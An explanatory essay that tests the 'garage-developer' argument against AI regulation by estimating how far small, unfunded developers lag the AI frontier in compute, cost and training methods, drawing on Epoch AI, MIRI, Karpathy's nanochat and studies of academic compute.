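# How Far Behind the AI Frontier Small, Unfunded Developers Are

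## What is the garage-developer argument, and what does it assume?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers and campaigners have proposed limits on this work, from licences to an international halt. A common objection is the garage-developer argument, which holds that restraining large AI companies is futile or harmful because small, unregulated developers would soon build the same dangerous systems.

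The garage-developer argument starts from a factual claim about how far individuals, volunteers and poorly funded groups are behind the frontier. People can check this claim even if they disagree about the politics. The frontier means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date. The public frontier includes only the systems that outsiders can use, so it can be some way behind the overall frontier. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic was withholding a potentially dangerous model called Mythos from the public, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

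### How a language model is made

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code one small piece at a time. What a model does depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. A computer finds these numbers by training the model. It feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the real one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

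In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the model learns from a large amount of text. Post-training covers the later, cheaper stages that shape its skills and behaviour. Developers might train the model on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, or have it attempt problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the figures Scher and colleagues use. One H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, would need more than a century to do that many operations, even at a generous estimate of 10¹⁵ per second, so developers connect thousands of chips.

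Data and algorithms (the methods of training) matter too, but compute has shown the fastest visible growth. Lennart Heim, who studies the policy of computing hardware, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Compute 101* that the compute behind cutting-edge systems had doubled every six months for ten years, which is twenty doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, would have given a 32-fold increase in that time. Bigger budgets and more specialised chips account for most of the difference, which is why cheaper hardware alone has not brought small developers level with large ones.

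Training a model produces a file of parameters, or weights. A model is closed if its developer keeps this file and lets outsiders use the model only through the developer's own service. It is open-weight if the developer publishes the file. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Developers do not usually publish the training data with the weights, so people who can download a model are still far from being able to make one.

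### The argument in steps

At its fairest the argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI becomes buildable. Someone, probably a large company, finds out how to make it.
2. The means spread. Compute gets cheaper every year, and methods travel through papers, released models and staff who change jobs.
3. Many small actors can therefore build a comparable system soon afterwards.
4. Limits on large companies then fail to prevent the system, or else they hand the lead to whoever is least careful.

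The writers who come closest to making this argument in print each defend part of the chain. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would push research into illegal labs inside the pausing countries, and that these labs would use hardware abroad to escape detection and put much less emphasis on safety. Belrose added that a pause would become harder to enforce over time, "since training hardware is increasingly cheap and miniaturized". This resembles the garage-developer argument, but a lab that rents a foreign data centre is not really a garage developer.

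Belrose's essay also includes a figure that helps test the argument's step about falling prices. The performance that a dollar buys in graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, a rate of 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, puts the training hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 25,000 Nvidia chips costing $10,000 each, or $250 million in all. At Belrose's rate, the same computing power would cost about $16 million after ten years and $1 million after twenty. Renting chips for a few months costs much less than buying them, so the true wait is shorter. Still, small developers could not train such a model "soon" unless training methods improved as well as chip prices. Those methods are improving. Scher and colleagues, who want strict limits, acknowledge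 that models of a given training scale quickly become more capable as algorithms and data get better.

John Carmack, a video game programmer, has made the boldest version of the claim that know-how is no obstacle. He was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks. *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022) relays an interview in which Carmack predicted that AGI would take tens of thousands of lines of code, "code that conceivably one individual could write". Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail* describes him as working independently on the problem, and reports his estimate that AGI was half a dozen insights away, with a 60% chance of initial success by 2030. Carmack was not arguing about regulation in either place. A short program can also need a vast amount of computation. For example, a program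 that imitated evolution in a large simulated world might be quite simple to write, but no computer on Earth could run it for long enough.

In 2023, the AI researcher François Chollet compared caps on the size or compute of AI models to caps on the size of databases, writing in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, "It's pointless and it won't age well." The prediction that caps won't age well fits the garage-developer argument if it means that an amount of compute that is extraordinary today will become ordinary. The comparison with databases is a different objection, that the technology itself does not need regulating, and it would apply even if no small developer ever caught up.

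Alexander rejects the factual claim. An H100 costs $40,000, so an ordinary home computer does not contain one. When Astral Codex Ten published the essay, the largest successful training run on scattered machines had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used proper AI chips. The essay defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. Plan A includes an estimate that a single frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander concedes that home hardware might start to matter if an economic boom doubled the world's output of consumer electronics, but at present growth rates he does not expect that doubling before the mid-2030s.

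The two camps disagree less about know-how than one might expect. PauseAI calls software harder to control than hardware, because it is only information and copies easily. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants tight control of powerful AI, writes in *Keep the Future Human* that "software proliferates easily" and therefore treats hardware as a core tool of governance. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a post in the newsletter From the New World that is wary of legislative compromise with AI-safety advocates, describes broad agreement that hardware is the part open to regulation. PauseAI does still treat expertise as a barrier. In explaining why AGI "is not inevitable", it says that AGI takes "hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks" as well as an unrestricted supply of the most complex hardware. But the dispute is mainly over whether a small actor can get enough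 compute.

### The premise and the conclusion

The argument's factual premise is that small developers soon get close to the frontier. Its policy conclusion is that limits on large companies are pointless or harmful. People often state the two together, but either can be true without the other.

Even if garage developers are hopelessly behind, a limit could still fail because of another large company. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates count against any national pause, but they concern rivals with large budgets. Belrose also raises objections that don't involve small developers, such as the worry that safety researchers would have only weaker models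 to study.

Even if the premise is true and a small group can match today's frontier in a few years, limits may still be useful. A few years' delay may be worth having, and governments may find a way to restrict the hardware as well as the companies. The most drastic version of the conclusion is that people who fear somebody will build a machine that destroys humanity should build a safer rival first. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, answered in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that trying to avert such machines altogether deserves at least some consideration.

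The premise does affect whether regulation would work, though. A reader commenting on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 essay on how governments would respond to an AI disaster, expected regulation to struggle if anyone could create AGI in a living room on a ten-year-old laptop, much as bans on strong encryption have not stopped teenagers from using encrypted messaging. If AGI needs specialised hardware that only very large corporations can afford, the commenter expected regulation to work surprisingly well, as it has in making new nuclear reactors hard to build in the United States. The laptop case would require a training method that uses far less compute, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a method could weaken their treaty.

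### Who counts as a small actor

A small actor, here, is a person or group that spends less than about $1 million on compute and has no corporate or state sponsor. The test is the compute bill, and headcount does not enter into it. A rich founder who works alone in a garage and spends $20 million on chips is no small actor. Three budget levels are enough for most comparisons:

- The hobbyist spends $10,000 or less. This does not buy one H100, either at Alexander's $40,000 or at the price of about $31,000 that follows from Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for sixteen.
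- The unsponsored academic or volunteer group spends up to $1 million, which buys around thirty H100s at the lower price and leaves nothing for electricity or the building.
- The compute-poor company, which is not a small actor, serves as a contrast. DeepSeek and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, are examples: funded businesses with roughly a tenth of the compute of a frontier company.

Readers often miss the difference between a volunteer group and a company with limited compute, because both look like underdogs beside OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of training the most recent open-weight models at more than $100 million each, at least a hundred times what the best-funded small actor can spend. Most of those models are Chinese, and big technology companies pay for them. Their success is evidence of what a company can do with less money than its rivals, but only weak evidence of what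 garage developers can do.

### Four things a small actor can do

"Having" an advanced AI model can mean four different things, and the lag differs for each. The lag is the time between the frontier first reaching a level of ability and a follower reaching it.

A small actor can use a model through its developer's service, which runs on the company's machines. The user needs almost no hardware, so anyone who can pay the fee can work at the public frontier on the day a company releases a model. But the company can refuse a request or close an account, and a government can ban a model, as the United States temporarily did in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable out of concern over hacking and terrorism.

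Running a model means downloading its open weights and doing the computation on hardware that one owns or rents. Nobody can withdraw the weights once they are downloaded. Adapting a model means changing those weights through extra training, called fine-tuning, often on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose. The examples may be outputs from a stronger model. Training on such outputs is called distillation, and it can pass on a good deal of ability cheaply.

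Building a model means starting from random numbers and doing the pretraining oneself. The from-scratch lag is the lag of a small actor who does this without anyone else's weights or outputs. Of using, running, adapting and building a model, only building needs nothing from the large companies. The garage-developer argument depends most on building, because a person who can only use, run or adapt companies' existing models cannot carry on where those companies stop.

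In August 2025, a student with a $5,000 desktop computer and a good gaming GPU could use the best public models through a subscription, with no lag at all. The models the student could run at home were somewhat further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by an AI research institute, includes a finding from that month that models small enough for consumer GPUs match frontier performance within a year. Adapting one of those models starts from the same lag. Building a model as capable as R1 from scratch would take far longer. The computation would take one H100 more than a century, and a gaming card longer still. Sixteen H100s, which cost half a million dollars, would need about eight years. Better methods will shorten the job, but the student is still many years behind at building models.

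### How to state a gap

Estimating how far behind a follower is requires a way to measure ability. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For example, one of Epoch AI's benchmarks tests visual and spatial reasoning with photographs of partly assembled flat-pack furniture. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that the ranking isn't decided by a single strong or weak subject.

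A benchmark gap can be expressed in points or in time. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. The tests record scores, and converting a score gap into months depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If frontier progress had been half as fast, the same eight points would have meant eight months. On the furniture test, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If the rise was steady, that lag equaled about 36 percentage points, a much bigger practical difference than "seven months" suggests. Once leader and follower both score close to full marks, a benchmark shows no gap, even if their abilities differ.

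The four-month lag applies to the best open-weight models, most of which come from funded companies. A small actor can get that close to the frontier only by running those models, and it needs enough hardware to do so.

A gap can also be measured by how much money the follower would have to spend to catch up. For building models, this is often the most informative measure, because it shows whether effort could close the gap. The chips for GPT-4 cost 25,000 times a hobbyist's whole budget and 250 times the budget of the best-funded volunteer group. But a gap measured in money goes out of date quickly, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling, and converting it into a time lag requires knowing how fast that cost is falling.

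## What does a small budget buy?

### What frontier companies spend

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September of that year. In all of 2023, the company spent $433 million. Its spending is now close to $40 billion a year and has been growing about fourfold annually, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $1 million about every thirteen minutes, which is the entire budget of the best-funded small actor.

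Part of that money pays for answering customers' requests, which a small actor who only wants to build a model does not have to do, so training costs make a fairer comparison. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including about $4.1 billion for training. The training costs alone are still more than 4,000 times the small actor's limit.

Counting chips avoids the problem of changing prices. Epoch AI converts each company's mix of chips into the number of H100s that would do the same work. Its median estimates for OpenAI are 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

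Estimates for individual training runs are easier to find in FLOP than in dollars. Epoch AI gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The largest run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies have probably done larger runs since without publishing the details. Many of these numbers are rough because, when a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size matters for ranking companies, but not much for comparing them with a small developer, where the ratios run into the thousands.

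### From dollars to FLOP

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning FLOP into dollars. Rearranged, it shows how much computation a budget buys:

FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Dividing the budget by the hourly rental price gives the number of hours one GPU can be rented, and multiplying by 3,600 converts those hours to seconds. Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second, which for an H100 is about 10¹⁵ at the 16-bit precision common in training. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

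Suppose a hobbyist has $10,000, rents H100s at $3 an hour and reaches 40% utilisation:

- $10,000 ÷ $3 = 3,333 GPU-hours
- 3,333 × 3,600 = 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds
- 1.2 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

GPT-3, the OpenAI model that first drew wide attention to this technology in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly 60 times what the hobbyist gets. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, roughly 800 times what the hobbyist gets. A budget of $1 million buys 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a hundred times the hobbyist's amount. That is about one and a half times the compute used for GPT-3 but only an eighth of that used for R1.

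The same assumptions give a rental price for each of the larger runs:

| Budget or model | Compute (FLOP) | Rental cost of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's budget | 5 × 10²¹ | $10,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | $0.6 million |
| Volunteer group's budget | 5 × 10²³ | $1 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | $8 million |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $44 million |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | $130 million |
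| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | $1 billion |

The chips used to train GPT-4 cost 250 times the volunteer group's budget, but renting enough H100 time to repeat the training would cost 44 times the budget. Even so, the group would need a thousand times its budget to match Grok 4. R1 was a small run by frontier standards. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, the OpenAI model whose approach R1 followed. That is ten times R1's total.

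The 40% is somewhat generous. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume 15–35%, partly because the Chinese companies they study used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. They also assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Over those ranges, $10,000 buys about 2 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers would raise the chip's peak speed by about half. Denain and Wu assume a lower percentage for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results, because the chips spend so much time generating attempts. The table therefore probably understates the cost of R1 and Grok 4, which both relied on reinforcement learning.

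A small team also has to learn to use its GPUs efficiently. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed short stretches of training for several well-known models on the sorts of GPU that universities own, and extrapolated to whole runs. With default settings, training took six times as long as the chips' advertised speed implied. They then searched through combinations of speed-ups, such as faster software for the most common calculations and ways of dividing a model between chips, and made training 4.3 times faster on average. The tests took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but a competent hobbyist can now use the published code to recover most of the lost speed.

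By their timings, training the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of research models from 2023, would take 15 days on eight H100s. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or about $8,600 at $3 an hour, which is close to the limit of what the hobbyist can afford. The 6.9-billion-parameter version, still far smaller than GPT-3 with its 175 billion parameters, would take 32 days and cost about $18,000.

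Training takes much longer for hobbyists who use their own machines. The RTX 3090, a gaming card that cost $1,300 at the time of the study, has less than a third of the memory of an H100. Two 3090s would need more than three months to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, and four would need nearly five years to train the 6.9-billion version.

### The cost of finding out what works

The table covers only the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer has to find out which methods and data work, usually by training many smaller models and discarding most of them. Developers also use compute to generate training data and to train models they never release.

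These preparations cost more than the final run. Denain and Wu attribute 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 to the final runs of released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts before selling shares, spent 22.6% and 12.3% on final runs. Both are far smaller than OpenAI, with MiniMax spending $141 million on research compute over the year in question and Z.ai spending $216 million. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they may account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending.

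If the volunteer group divided its $1 million as OpenAI did, it would have $96,000 for the final training run. That would buy about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 15% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Dividing the money as MiniMax did would buy about a third of GPT-3's training compute.

Once a frontier company has shown that an idea works, followers could skip the experiments and put most of their money into the final run. Denain and Wu point out that this might let a competitor reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. If so, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't settle the matter. But even MiniMax and Z.ai, which are well behind the frontier and have plenty of published research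 to draw on, spend most of their research compute on something other than the final run.

A small group could go further than these companies by copying a complete published recipe, down to the settings. This is probably the best use of $1 million. But the group could only get results that have a published recipe, and it would have no money for a second attempt if the run failed.

### Rental and memory prices

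GPU rental prices fell for most of 2025 and have risen since. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The consultancy IntuitionLabs found the same reversal in providers' price lists. The GPU rental company Lambda charged $3.99 an hour for an H100 in October 2026, up from $2.99 in 2025.

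These measures cover different kinds of rental, and small customers usually pay the higher prices. At $1.70 an hour, $10,000 would buy about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, but a year's contract for even one H100 at that price costs almost $15,000. The advertised median of $3.53 is closer to what someone renting for a few weeks would pay, and at that price $10,000 buys about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Chip supply is an obstacle as well as price. To spend $1 million in a month at $3 an hour per chip, the volunteer group would have to rent about 460 H100s at once. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Large AI companies were renewing their contracts on older chips, so those chips weren't available to other renters. With 64 chips, the group would need about seven months to spend its budget.

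The increase has been steepest for the newest chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks advertised prices across 75 providers. The median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although some of that rise may reflect a change in which chips were on offer. The group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Small developers can therefore avoid much of the increase by using older chips, though their training will be slower.

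Hardware has also become more expensive to buy. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of computer memory in early 2026 were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Manufacturers also raised the price of AI servers by more than their own costs had risen. Before these increases, owning was much cheaper than renting for anyone with steady work for the chips. Khandelwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that a machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

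### What academics have

University researchers are the best-documented group with small compute budgets. Many have grants or use machines that their university paid for, so not all of them are small actors in the strict sense. If anything, their hardware should be better than an unfunded developer's.

When Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, the typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time. Some had eight to sixteen for days, or four for weeks. Only 10% had access to any H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting GPUs. 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which rules out training large models however long they wait. At the extremes, one professor's college had no cluster, just four RTX 3090s in a desktop, while a Swiss respondent expected to share a national pool of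 10,000 H100s. The survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Larger samples show a similar typical number of chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) found a median of four GPUs in conference papers from 2022 to 2024 about large general-purpose models. In its survey of 229 first authors, most projects used one to eight GPUs, with little change over the three years. Papers somewhat understate the hardware. Among authors whose own accounts could be compared with their papers, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper mentioned. Only papers about pretraining used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

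The chips themselves have improved. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) collected the hardware reported in 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. The median peak speed of a paper's largest setup, calculated by multiplying the number of GPUs by the peak speed of each, rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the speed of four A100s. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 11.7% used nine or more. These figures leave out the many papers that did not report their hardware and include industry papers, which tend to use more.

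Public programmes help some researchers. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US scheme that shares out computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But researchers at universities in the top category for research activity received roughly three-quarters of the computing time on the country's existing shared machines from 2014 to 2023. Someone working alone outside a university would have even less chance of getting a large allocation.

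### Is the ratio growing?

The ratio between the top and bottom budgets is growing quickly. Anthropic's compute bill in 2023 was 433 times the $1 million limit for a small actor, and at the late-2026 rate it is about 40,000 times that limit. Some of the increase comes from serving more customers, but the largest training runs have also grown. Epoch AI estimates that their compute has increased about fivefold a year for language models since 2020 (plausible range four to six). This growth extends beyond one company. The first model Epoch AI recorded above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and it extrapolates that about 30 such models will exist by the start of 2027.

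The computation a small budget buys grows much more slowly. A hobbyist's $10,000 is fixed, so it buys more only as chips improve. At the historical rate that Belrose cited, a doubling every 2.5 years, that is about 1.3-fold a year, and the recent rise in rental prices has worked against it. Academics have done a little better. Chen and colleagues found that the median speed of researchers' chips grew about 14-fold from 2020 to 2025, or 1.7-fold a year. At fivefold a year, the total computation in a frontier training run grows about 3,000-fold in five years. Chip speed and total computation are different measures, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large.

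University computing centres show the same pattern. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which covers more than 50 leading universities, reports that their high-performance computing (HPC) capacity has grown about 18% a year, compared with 43% for American national laboratories and 78% for industry.

Growth in frontier compute may slow. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI's data centres reach 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, as the company forecasts internally, their capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold in the two years before. That would still be much faster than growth in the compute a fixed budget buys, so a small developer's best hope of keeping up is that better methods will keep reducing the compute needed for a given result.

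## How fast does an old result get cheaper to match?

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, shows how much a small developer can gain from better methods and cheaper chips. One programmer has spent years trying to match it for as little money as possible.

### The falling price of GPT-2

The programmer is Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, who now works independently. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, calculated the original training cost. OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. Each chip rented for $8 an hour, so the total was about $43,000.

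Karpathy's program, nanochat, trains a small chatbot from scratch on one machine with eight H100s, which rents for about $24 an hour. When Willison wrote about its release in October 2025, it needed 12 hours, or nearly $300, to slightly outperform GPT-2. On 29 January 2026 Karpathy reached that level in 3.04 hours, for $73. By 4 March it took 2.02 hours and cost $48. According to the project's page, *nanochat*, the cost falls to about $15 on a "spot" machine, which the cloud provider rents at a discount but can take back at any time.

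The fall from $43,000 to $73 is 590-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, an AI researcher at MIT, tries to break down the part of that fall up to 2024, when Karpathy matched GPT-2 for $672. Gundlach estimates that a dollar bought about ten times as much computation in 2024 as in 2019. The 2024 run also needed only a third of the FLOP, because it made a single pass through FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, whereas OpenAI seems to have put a smaller collection through the model about ten times. That leaves a factor of a little over two for software that kept the chips busier. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be off by a factor of four. The tenfold hardware gain also assumes the H100's top speed with 8-bit numbers. At its 16-bit speed, the hardware saving would be only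 five- or sixfold, and software would account for more of the fall.

Since 2024 the chip has stayed the same, so nearly all of the further ninefold fall came from methods. These included Muon, a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters after each training step), and changes to the model's internal design. *Leaderboard*, the project's log of record runs, lists the savings from each change in early 2026. Switching to 8-bit numbers cut the time by 4%, and showing the model more text before each adjustment cut it by another 5%. Then a volunteer found that ClimbMix, a text collection from Nvidia, worked better than FineWeb-Edu, and switching to it cut the time by 27%. Karpathy had already tried three other collections without any gain.

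By 9 March the time was 1.80 hours. AI agents found all of that last improvement on their own by testing changes on a smaller model. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days.

To match GPT-2, a model has to beat its score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. When Karpathy ran the $48 recipe seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three runs fell short. A model of this grade can write a story or a poem and answer simple questions, but it also makes things up, and Karpathy compares a conversation with it to "talking to a kindergartener". The $100 version of October 2025 solved fewer than one in ten grade-school maths problems or simple programming exercises. The 590-fold fall in cost applies to this level of ability, which nobody proposes to regulate.

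The $48 also leaves out the cost of finding the recipe, which anyone who copies the published version doesn't have to pay. Many of the recipe's ideas came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that each further 1% improvement in that contest costs roughly $2,500 of human labour. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 70 improvements and cost about $170,000.

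### How much do methods improve each year?

Researchers usually leave hardware out and estimate how much less computation it takes each year to reach a given level of ability. They call this algorithmic progress, although it includes gains from better training data. Multiplying it by the yearly gain in computation per dollar, about 1.3-fold at the rate Belrose cited, gives the yearly fall in cost.

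At GPT-2's scale, the measured rates are low. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. Compared with 2019, the 2025 data cut the compute 12-fold and the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Because the savings overlap, the two together cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

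The NanoGPT speedrun implies nearly the same rate. Its contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold gain. Gundlach spreads that gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold after a rough allowance for better data. Progress within the contest was much faster, at more than sixfold a year, but came mostly from catching up with published research. In April 2026 METR sorted the 77 records by where the ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing ideas gave a 3.0-fold speed-up, and new inventions gave a 1.6-fold speed-up.

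Estimates from larger models are higher. The most cited, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, found a 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects published estimates that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess of around tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

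The highest well-known figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the draft treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the yearly fall in the training compute followers need to match a given score. Its author sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks, tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each score level so far, and fitted a line to each decline. A weighted average of the lines gives a 57-fold fall per year, which the title rounds up, and the median gives 16-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with a range from twofold to 200-fold.

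### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the spread is noise. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and few models reach any given score, so each of MIRI's lines depends on a handful of points. The yearly rates for single score levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute by the estimates MIRI used. Methods did not improve that much in a week, so xAI had probably used more compute than it needed. Ho and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and got a median of about tenfold a year, but their results ranged from twofold to 400-fold and they considered the method unreliable.

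The estimates also measure different things. The speedrun covers only pretraining, on a fixed collection of text, to a fixed accuracy at predicting the next word. MIRI's figure uses benchmark scores, so it also captures better data and post-training. Those improvements are real progress, but benchmark scores can overstate it when developers tune their models to the tests. The MIRI figure also uses each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, where the model computes for longer before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use.

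Including distilled models matters most when estimating the lag for a small actor who builds alone. MIRI's author deliberately includes them because in practice developers will use whatever models exist. That makes sense for estimating how soon a dangerous ability will spread by any route. But the from-scratch lag excludes distillation, so the 60-fold rate should not be used to estimate it. It is hard to say how much lower the rate would be without distillation, because many developers don't disclose whether they used it.

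The gain from better algorithms also depends on the amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the period that Ho and colleagues studied. Those innovations accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, against the 22,000-fold estimate. They then compared the Transformer, which underlies almost all current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If the trend continues to the amounts of compute used in 2023, the gain from this one change reaches 352-fold, and all the changes together come to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude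 short of the scale to which they extend the trend.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from new methods than small ones do. They calculate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress might amount to only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold from Moore's law. This matters less for today's hobbyist, who can buy 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the 1.3 × 10²² that Gundlach and colleagues use as the 2023 budget. The hobbyist can therefore get most of the extrapolated gains, except those from methods that only help in much larger runs.

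The rate also depends on the older model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only part of their network for each piece of text. The models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so the comparison with Transformers shows no progress.

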